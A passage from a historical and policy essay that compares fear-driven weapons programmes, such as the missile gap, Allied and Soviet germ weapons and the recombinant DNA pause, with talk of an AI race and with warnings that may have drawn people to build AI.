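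In August 1960, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gave three forecasts of how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The CIA director favoured 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief warned that dismissing the lack of evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force argued, much as Groves had, that the missiles existed and the others were failing to find them.

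The Air Force would also operate most of the American missiles built in response. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous" but say the most exaggerated ones came from the service likely to benefit. The Army and Navy had a motive to guess low because they competed with the Air Force for money, so their more accurate estimates do not prove that they were more objective.

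New satellites photographed large parts of the Soviet Union from August 1960, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. That September CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10–25 launchers. The United States already had about 40 ICBMs, so it was ahead. The estimate forecast 75–125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

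### What the United States built anyway

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and asked Congress for more missiles in the spring of 1961. His administration continued the expansion after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 submarines carrying another 656 nuclear missiles.

There was a case for some of this buildup, because the newer missiles were in underground silos or at sea, where a surprise attack was less likely to destroy them. A president therefore had less reason to fire them in haste. But this doesn't explain why the country needed so many. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He still defended the decisions of 1961, on the grounds that nobody could then be sure how fast the Soviets would expand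 their arsenal.

Belfield thinks the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That estimate seems too high for their development, because President Eisenhower gave the American ICBM top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. It is more plausible for the size of the force.

Khrushchev's bluff had helped to cause the American expansion, which in turn probably made the Soviet Union build more ICBMs. It did not cause the Soviet Union to enter the race, because the Soviet Union already had ICBMs. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to offset the American lead. His successors then built ICBMs quickly and at great expense to match the American force, and had about 1,500 launchers by October 1972. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says American analysts failed to recognise what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American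 deployments.

This looks like a spiral, but Jervis is cautious about such explanations. In Cuba, Khrushchev also wanted to pressure the West over Berlin. That aim was offensive, though Jervis thinks Khrushchev's reasons for caring about Berlin were partly defensive. Khrushchev announced the largest nuclear test in history on 17 October 1961, four days before an American speech exposed the bluff, so Belfield goes beyond the evidence in describing the test, held on 30 October, as a response to that speech.

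Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, believed in the missile gap. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. Belfield quotes Ellsberg's later judgement that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on "a wrong problem" and made the world less safe. Belfield sees the same urgency and sense of mission among people worried about AI, and advises them to check that a race really exists before joining it.

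When Belfield's essay appeared, some readers objected that he had chosen cases in which people overestimated a rival. He agreed that two cases could not show whether overestimating or underestimating is more common. American analysts also underestimated the Soviet Union. They expected its first atomic bomb later than 1949, and in the 1960s they underestimated the number of its ICBMs by about as much as they had previously overestimated it.

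### Germ weapons against a programme that barely existed

The Allies had some reason to fear German germ weapons. In the First World War, German agents had infected horses and mules bound for Allied armies with anthrax and glanders. In 1934 the British journalist Wickham Steed claimed that Germans had secretly released bacteria in the Paris Metro to study how an attack might spread. Nobody established that his documents were genuine, but British officials began to examine the threat. From 1937 Frederick Banting, the Canadian codiscoverer of insulin, warned that Germany might use disease as a weapon. He urged Canada and Britain to prepare to retaliate.

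In 1940 Britain set up a biological weapons group at Porton Down, its chemical warfare station. In 1942 the group exploded anthrax bombs near tethered sheep on Gruinard, a Scottish island that remained unsafe for decades. It also made about five million cattle cakes containing anthrax, to drop on German farmland if Germany used germ weapons first. Canada produced anthrax on an island in the St Lawrence River and tested weapons on the prairie at Suffield, Alberta.

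The United States opened its main germ-weapons centre at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943. The camp later became Fort Detrick, where Bruce Ivins worked. The Americans also equipped a factory in Indiana to make anthrax bombs, and Britain ordered 500,000 of them in 1944. The war ended before the factory produced any anthrax.

Germany had almost nothing comparable. Hitler forbade offensive germ-weapons research in 1942. A committee formed the next year worked mostly on defence, although some of its members wanted to go further. A planned research institute near Posen, now Poznań, was still unfinished when the Soviet army approached in 1945.

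Given Germany's record, it was reasonable to develop vaccines and study what an attack might do. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies stockpiled more than a million doses of a vaccine against botulinum toxin. But they had little evidence of a German programme to justify half a million anthrax bombs. The main argument for the bombs was that the threat of retaliation would deter Germany, but the Allies kept the bombs secret, so they could not deter Germany. American officials also worried about Japan, which did have a large programme, but Japan was not the reason Britain and Canada had begun theirs.

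Britain, Canada and the United States continued their germ weapons programmes after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the reason for them, as it had for the atomic bomb. Britain burned nearly all its anthrax-laced cattle cakes but kept working on germ weapons into the 1950s, with Canada's help. The United States expanded its programme during the Korean War and gave it up only in 1969.

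Fear of Germany led other countries to start germ-weapons programmes, mainly on the Allied side. Banting lobbied the British, and the British and Canadians then encouraged the Americans, who had far more money and factories. Germany became more interested after its troops captured a French germ-weapons laboratory in 1940, but Hitler's ban prevented a large programme. The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since the 1920s, so the Allied programmes did not prompt it to start.

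## Warnings that made others want the technology

The missile gap grew out of warnings about a rival. Warnings about a technology can also start a contest. When people hear that a technology is dangerously powerful, those who want power may pay more attention to how powerful it is than to the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an attention hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011), his paper on the risks of spreading true information. Drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk of harm even when the idea is already public, because people who want to do harm have many possible methods and limited time to explore them.

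Suppose a group could pursue any of 20 methods of attack but can investigate only two. If it chooses at random, it has a 10% chance of investigating the most dangerous one. If its enemies keep naming that method in public, the chance could approach 100%. Bostrom's own example is a country that talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, from which an attacker may infer that viruses are more promising than ordinary explosives.

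Bostrom distinguishes this from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough to get a capable developer started. He notes that demonstrating that something is possible can have the same effect, as Hiroshima did for Stalin. Several founders of AI companies both warned about AI and demonstrated it, so people can easily blame their warnings for effects that their products caused.

Bostrom does not recommend silence. Clumsy attempts to hide an idea can make it look valuable, as when Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had gone silent about fission. Bostrom writes that "one likes to believe" that studying a risk usually reduces it, but this is a hope, and he does not estimate in the paper how often warnings backfire.

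### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, supposedly concluded that germ weapons must be effective if so many countries wanted to ban them. He later led Unit 731, which developed such weapons in occupied China and killed prisoners in experiments.

The evidence that the Geneva Protocol's ban drew Ishii to germ weapons is weak. Tsuneishi, a leading specialist, introduces the link with "It is said" and cites no document in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005). Popular accounts such as TheCollector's *Unit 731* present it as fact. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* reports that Ishii promoted germ weapons as cheaper than conventional ones, which would have appealed to his superiors whatever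 he thought of the treaty.

The historian Sheldon Harris writes in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that Ishii believed in germ weapons by 1926, so the timing fits. But Harris also describes him as an ultranationalist who wanted to advance his career. Officers in dozens of countries could have read the same treaty, and very few built anything like Unit 731. If the story is true, Ishii used the Protocol to argue for germ weapons, but he still needed a militarised state to supply money and prisoners.

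By the end of 1939 Ishii's network had a staff of 10,045. Harris puts its annual spending at about $90 million in 1998 dollars. Tsuneishi documents 850 deaths in its experiments by July 1943, and specialists widely accept a figure of 3,000 killed at the main site by 1945. Harris cites estimates of several hundred thousand deaths from Japan's medical crimes, a much broader category.

Japan's germ warfare programme mostly failed to produce effective weapons. In 1940 Japanese aircraft spread plague in the city of Ningbo, where 106 people died. Tsuneishi considers even this a military failure, given the risk to the bombers. In 1942 a much larger attack made more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers ill and killed over 1,700, according to a captured Japanese medic, and the army's general staff lost confidence in germ weapons. Ishii had admitted in 1941 that spreading disease deliberately was harder than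 he once thought. If he had inferred from the ban that the weapons worked, he was largely wrong.

### Zawahiri's message

The evidence about al-Qaeda is much better. In 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two used computers for $1,100 after his laptop was smashed in Afghanistan. According to ArtsJournal (2004), thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell, and Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one. Cullison described the computers' files in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

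One file was a message of 15 April 1999 from Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that "we only became aware of them" after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying about how easy they were to make, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*. American officials had been worrying in public. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, used a bag of sugar as a prop when he warned about anthrax on television.

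Zawahiri's private message fits the mechanism Bostrom describes almost exactly, and he had no reason to embarrass American officials. But he was also trying to persuade Atif to start a programme, and his "only" looks like an exaggeration. The Combating Terrorism Center writes elsewhere that al-Qaeda members escalated their chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, so some of them had been interested for years. The warnings probably affected which weapons Zawahiri chose more than whether al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction.

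The programme began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Qaeda tested crude chemicals on animals and explored several biological agents. A former CIA officer says in the Deccan Herald that Zawahiri's recruits got further, setting up a laboratory and obtaining deadly anthrax strains before September 2001. Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, so either the work was harder than the warnings implied or the American invasion stopped it in time.

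Ishii and Zawahiri both seem to have overestimated what they could do with biological weapons. People drawn to AI by warnings about it are less likely to be disappointed, because the technology works and there is a market for it.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when respectable people dismissed the subject, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Alton also quotes the phrase "critical in the decision" in *The end is nigh*.

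The claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind is well supported, since he helped introduce its founders to Peter Thiel. But the founders already wanted to build AGI, so the case shows that someone worried about AI can help people build it. It doesn't show that a warning made them want to.

Altman ought to know why he started OpenAI, but he was also teasing Yudkowsky, his best-known critic. In their founding emails, Altman and Musk dwell on Google. But both men also knew Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which developed many of the same worries as Yudkowsky's writing. Musk recommended it in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, three months before he proposed the lab to Musk. Warnings therefore quite likely contributed to OpenAI's founding, through Bostrom at least as much as through Yudkowsky.

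It is very hard to believe that Yudkowsky sped up AI "more than anyone else." The inventors of the transformer and the team behind GPT-3 have stronger claims, and many of them would have worked on AI even if he had never written anything.

Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival, and he blamed Musk for turning a field with some spirit of cooperation into a dispute over who would control AI. In 2018 Yudkowsky's institute began keeping most new research private by default, partly because its ideas might help people build AI faster. By 2022 he thought humanity was not going to solve alignment. But blaming Musk does not fully answer Altman. If Yudkowsky's arguments helped convince Musk that AI would decide the future, Musk's wish to control it was foreseeable, even though Yudkowsky was urging something else.

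### Talk of a race between America and China

Some warnings are about who will get the technology. The first careful study of such talk in AI was a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) summarises their argument that people who believe they are in a race may treat ethical checks as "impediments" and that research groups may stop cooperating.

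By then politicians had begun to talk this way. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Vladimir Putin's remark in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will lead the world, and a Chinese plan from July 2017 to become the global leader by 2030. China's plan came first, so Putin's remark cannot have prompted it. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that a demonstration of AI had prompted the plan. They called the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol a kind of Sputnik moment for China.

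In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and in important ways remains one. He thinks a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that China's government does not describe its aims in these terms. He sees the real race as one among companies based mostly in the United States, and thinks many people who promote the story profit from the investment and lenient rules that follow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a long extract from his argument.

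Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement that Alexandr Wang ran when Trump took office in 2025, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had a commercial interest in saying so, because his company, Scale AI, sold data services to AI developers and the military, but he could still have been right about China.

The language has grown stronger since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that America is leading China and will continue to. The paper finds that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. It is harder to know what China's leaders say in private, and public statements are a poor guide in either direction. Soviet leaders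 in the 1950s, for example, boasted about missiles they did not have.

### How talk of a race could start one

Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection worry that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Whether such talk can cause a race depends on what each side thinks it would gain.

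*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it has reason to race even if no one tells it that its rival is racing.

They reject this picture, partly because racing is dangerous for the winner too. A small extension of their example shows why that matters. Let c be the chance that a country's own racing ends in catastrophe, which it values at 0, the same as losing. Let p be the chance it gives to its rival racing. It then races if:

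(1 − c)(4 − 2p) > 3(1 − p)

If c is 25% or less, the country races whenever there is any chance that its rival will. If c is 50%, it races only when p is above 50%, so a speech that raises p from 40% to 60% would make it race. In this example, race talk has no effect on leaders who dismiss the danger, since they would race anyway. It does the most harm among leaders who take the danger seriously and would otherwise have held back.

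### Whether the talk changed spending

Most American AI spending is private, and the companies that increased it after ChatGPT were competing mainly with one another. If talk of a race with China increased public spending, the federal budget should reflect the increase. In 2021 a national commission that warned about China asked Congress to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. In 2025 the government was spending a small fraction of that.

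The better example is the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. Its supporters talked constantly about China, but they also pointed to a recent chip shortage and a dependence on Taiwanese factories, so talk about China was one cause among several.

China's main state fund for semiconductors raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first round came before most talk of an AI race. The second followed American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, and the third followed the export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Losing access to foreign chips gives a government an obvious reason to fund its own, whatever American politicians say. The Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of AI financing over five years in January 2025, the same month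 as the American Stargate project, but it had presumably begun planning the programme before Stargate was announced.

American warnings about AI may still have affected Chinese spending indirectly. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo argues that American worries about the misuse of advanced AI came to focus on China in 2021 and 2022, and that this shift led to the export controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect". If both are right, warnings about AI contributed to a policy that pushed China to spend more. This seems more plausible than Chinese officials wanting the technology because they heard the warnings, but the argument rests on timing, and the United States also had ordinary military reasons for the controls.

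The evidence that race talk affected regulation is clearer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it as a central argument against AI rules in the United States. OpenAI has argued that copyright restrictions would hurt America's chances against China, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that Trump began his second term by cancelling President Biden's requirement that AI companies report basic safety information, and six months later published a plan titled "Winning the Race". But Republicans often oppose regulation and had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, so Trump might have cancelled it without any talk of China.

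American policy has also been less consistent than the slogans about an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing if it mainly wants to reach AGI first, which gives it a reason to slow its competitors. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

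### What silence would have cost

People who warn about AI can reply that if they had stayed silent, the builders would have continued with most of their critics gone. AlphaGo and ChatGPT would have impressed governments and investors anyway. The warnings also brought people and money into safety research and persuaded legislators to act. Biden's reporting rule and the British safety summit of 2023 were both partly responses to them.

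Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises talk of extinction for drawing attention, resources and regulation away from present harms such as workplace surveillance, while governments set up task forces on frontier AI. This is some of the best testimony that the warnings produced safety policy, because a critic who regrets their influence has little reason to exaggerate it.

Warnings about AI then helped to bring in a reporting rule, but warnings about China gave its opponents a reason to remove it. People who warn about AI cannot control how others use the warning, but they can avoid adding that a rival country is about to win the race. Altman and Amodei have both said that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

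An attention hazard is greatest when few people know about an idea, so a warning to investors in 2010 could attract a builder more easily than a warning in 2026. But hardly anyone was working on AI safety in 2010 either, so each person a warning recruited to that work made a larger difference. Early warnings therefore probably did both more harm and more good per listener than later ones.

An experiment could separate some of these effects. Researchers could give officials or investors the same description of an AI system, add a warning of catastrophe for one group and a claim that China is ahead for another, and ask everyone how much they would spend on development and on safety. If the catastrophe warning raised only the safety figure, the fear that warnings attract builders would look exaggerated. If it also raised the development figure, Altman's story about OpenAI would look less like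 a special case. However, people may not spend what they say they would in a survey, and a warning can matter even if it attracts only one person like Musk.

Spending records could help show whether warnings lead others to develop the technology. If they do, development budgets should rise after prominent warnings that come without any new capability, as well as after demonstrations like AlphaGo. The best-known warning, the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives that extinction from AI should be a global priority, came two months after GPT-4, too soon to separate their effects on spending. Private records from before a decision, like the *Musk v. Altman* emails, are more useful. The minutes of the meetings that produced China's 2017 plan would show whether the planners were thinking about AlphaGo, American warnings or neither.

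## Where warnings led to restraint, and what the comparisons can prove

People who worry about races often cite the German bomb scare and the missile gap because fear backfired in both. Cases chosen for that reason can show how fear backfires, but not how often. Suppose one frightened government in four builds a weapon it later regrets, and the other three hold back. If historians write about 90% of the regretted weapons but only 20% of the decisions to hold back, fear will have backfired in 60% of the cases they describe, compared with 25% of all cases.

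A fair count has to include governments that stopped. Sweden did research towards a nuclear bomb after 1945 and gave it up in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs, partly from fear of Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and dismantled them around 1990 as that threat faded. The count should also include governments that were worried but never started, though they left historians little evidence. In biology, the pause in genetic engineering in 1974 and the American decision to give up germ weapons in 1969 are two well-documented cases of restraint.

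### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to put foreign genes into bacteria, so many more laboratories would soon be able to try similar experiments.

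Biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee of 11, which included Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself. The committee asked only for care in using other animal DNA.

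Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compares it with the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep atomic research from Germany. That attempt was secret, whereas the biologists announced their pause in two leading journals.

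In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with some lawyers and journalists. The scientists replaced the pause with graded rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Containment could be physical, such as controlled airflow, or biological, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens. NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the meeting's recommendations were the model for the NIH guidelines still in use.

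The pause held partly because the people who called for it were the ones best able to do the experiments. It also helped that the pause lasted only about seven months and let most genetic research carry on. Biologists build their careers on publications, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the result or reveal the breach by publishing it.

The pause was also easier to arrange because no company yet stood to lose sales. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said there had "as yet been no practical application" of the new techniques. But this was changing quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. A similar pause would probably have been harder to arrange two years later.

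### Who controlled the rules

Critics objected that scientists had kept control of their own regulation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. NIH then became the regulator of research that it funded and wanted to succeed.

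Some outsiders did get a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Members of Congress proposed several laws in 1977, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

Defenders can point out that nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA in the way Berg's committee feared, and that NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, so the scientists had if anything been too strict. This answers the charge that they were reckless, but not Kennedy's complaint about who decided. The people who judged that the danger had passed also had the most to gain from saying so, and some of them had companies by then.

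### America gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The American programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort", according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. The military destroyed its stocks over the next few years but continued research on defence.

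Officials gave several reasons, including that germ weapons were unpredictable and that the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, also warned that the United States was developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. He argued that the United States had more to gain than almost any other country from keeping such weapons rare. Fear of germ weapons therefore helped persuade the US government to stop building them.

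Britain had proposed a treaty banning germ weapons a few months earlier. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the research ban and inspections that Britain had proposed. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

### The Soviet Union does the opposite

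*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, while it was negotiating the treaty. Soviet scientists had been working on germ weapons since 1928 and now planned to improve them with genetic engineering. The enlarged programme had 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight factories that could together start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts its staff at 65,000.

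One of its main projects, Bonfire, aimed to make bacteria such as anthrax and plague resistant to several antibiotics. Berg's committee had asked everyone to defer this kind of experiment. The claim that everyone observed the moratorium can therefore be checked only for open laboratories. However, Soviet biologists were probably too far behind in 1974 to have broken it.

The reasons for the expansion are uncertain because the Russian archives are closed. Zilinskas (*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, 2016) attributes much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet genetics had fallen badly behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the field. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and apparently found that generals would pay for weapons although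 nobody would fund medicines. He could argue that the Americans would surely use genetic engineering to make new pathogens.

His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing germ weapons programme and had to defend it against colleagues in the defence ministry, who thought it achieved little and was unnecessary given nuclear weapons. Nixon's officials had concluded much the same about the American programme. The Soviet Union might have followed the American example if Smirnov's colleagues had won the argument.

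Distrust of Nixon helped Smirnov's side. In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the Soviet programme told Zilinskas and his coauthor, Milton Leitenberg, that the secret police had assured them in briefings that the Americans were still making germ weapons. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, adds that Soviet officials expected the United States to cheat because they would have done so themselves.

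The programme stayed hidden for years. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, only 30 people were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons, according to Leitenberg's 2013 slides for CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. When anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 68 people, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments got detailed evidence only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected in October 1989.

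Even then the programme continued. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to stop. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Internal papers published by the National Security Archive show that Soviet officials chose to keep concealing it after Pasechnik's defection.

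### Did American disinformation encourage it?

American intelligence may have made Soviet distrust worse. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, described false reports that the United States had kept a hidden germ weapons programme after Nixon's announcement. The reports reached Moscow through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. Garthoff suggested that the deception might have encouraged the Soviet expansion.

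The FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological weapons research since the mid-1960s. After November 1969 they added the claim about a hidden programme without telling the rest of the government. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation had ended by the middle of that year. Wellerstein points out that disinformation is hard to withdraw, because a spy's employers have little reason to believe a later message retracting the first.

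Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the disinformation operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. They thought it might have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*) and might have caused a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the disinformation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

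Leitenberg based this on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers, none of which mention the disinformation. But the papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision, and very few people had clearance to know why the leaders made it. The lack of any mention is therefore only modest evidence against Garthoff's suggestion. The timing fits it, since the false reports arrived just before the leadership approved the expansion.

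Still, the programme was more than 40 years old, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to enlarge it. The disinformation was probably not decisive, though it may have helped Smirnov against his sceptical colleagues. Deceiving a frightened rival was reckless, as Khrushchev's bluff about missiles had been.

### What the Soviet case says about restraint

The United States gave up working biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and has not gone back to them. Both countries later signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union violated it for almost two decades. These cases show that a competitor can stop on its own, but that its example may not be enough to make a rival stop.

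American restraint survived partly because the Soviet Union gained so little by cheating. It never completed a long-range missile to carry germs, and its aircraft could have delivered them to Alaska but not to the rest of the continental United States. Its stockpile in 1990 consisted of ordinary strains, because the genetically engineered ones had not gone into production. The United States could also have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no such substitute, and a rival that cheated might gain a great deal.

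Inspections would have made cheating harder, though events in 1990 and 1991 suggest that detecting cheating does not always stop it. The AI companies' 2026 pacing proposals also lack an agreed way to check compliance.

### The cases side by side

In the table, an outside authority is anyone with power to stop the work other than the people doing it.

| Case | Was the feared rival real? | Capability or protection? | Could it stay secret? | Did profit depend on continuing? | Could an outside authority stop it? | Did it end when its reason did? |
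|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1940s | Barely; Germany did small-scale research | Capability | Yes, except from Soviet spies | No | Yes, the president | No |
| American missile build-up | Yes, but far weaker than feared | Capability | Partly | For contractors | Yes, the president and Congress | No |
| Allied germ weapons | Hardly; Germany had almost nothing | Both | Yes | No | Yes, governments | No; the Soviet Union became the new reason |
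| Japanese and al-Qaeda germ weapons | Fear of a rival was not the main motive | Capability | Yes | No | Only their own leaders | War ended or disrupted them |
| American germ weapons, given up in 1969 | Yes | Capability | Yes | No | Yes, the president | It ended while the rival continued |
| Soviet germ weapons after 1971 | No; the Americans had stopped | Capability | Yes, for almost 20 years | No, but research budgets did | In theory, the Politburo | No |
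| Recombinant DNA pause | The fear was of accidents | Capability | Hard to combine with publishing | Not yet | Yes, NIH for its grantees | Rules loosened as the fear faded |
| Biodefense after 2001 | The attack was real, but probably came from an insider | Mostly protection | Partly | No, but research budgets did | Yes, Congress and regulators | No; natural disease became a further reason |
| AI labs | Yes; Google led in 2015 | Capability, plus safety research | Partly | Yes | Governments, each within its own borders | No; new rivals replaced Google |

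Five programmes that fear started or enlarged outside AI carried on after the original reason had weakened or gone: the atomic bomb, the missile build-up, Allied germ weapons, Soviet germ weapons and biodefense. This is suggestive, but even a random sample of five would prove little. If a share x of all such programmes ended on time, the chance of finding none among five would be:

(1 − x)⁵

That chance is still 5% when x is 45%, so even if nearly half of all such programmes ended on time, a researcher could by bad luck pick five that did not. These five are also not a random sample, and they are not independent, because the same governments appear repeatedly and one programme often provoked another. South Africa's bombs, which are not in the table, are a counterexample to the pattern.

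The table also can't show which feature matters most, because six features with two possible answers each give 64 combinations, and there are only nine cases. It can rule out sweeping claims, such as the claim that the absence of a profit motive is enough to produce restraint. In both cases of restraint, the people deciding could stop without losing their income, which may have made stopping easier. But the Manhattan Project continued even though nobody's income depended on it in the way an AI company depends on its models.

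AI labs are also the only builders in the table that depend on selling the technology they feared, so the other cases give little direct evidence about whether such builders stop when their reason for building goes away. The closest comparison is recombinant DNA after 1976. Companies that took no NIH money were not bound by the NIH's guidelines, though most said they would follow them. The guidelines then loosened as the industry grew, but evidence that the work was safe grew at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the loosening was due to commercial pressure.

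### Where the biodefense comparison fits

The comparison with biodefense is most useful for explaining how the number of labs grew, since in both fields each organisation judged its own need for a lab and nobody was responsible for the total. The incident record is also relevant in one respect, because inspectors missed most of the serious laboratory accidents and there is no obvious reason to expect AI companies to notice all of their own.

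The biodefense comparison fails on competition, because biodefense laboratories mostly did not try to be first, apart from the usual rivalry over publications. If a laboratory in Texas tested an anthrax vaccine before one in Boston, the Boston laboratory lost some prestige but had no reason to cut its safety checks to survive. Adding a laboratory created another place where an accident could happen but did little to make the others less careful, whereas adding an AI company can also make its competitors less careful.

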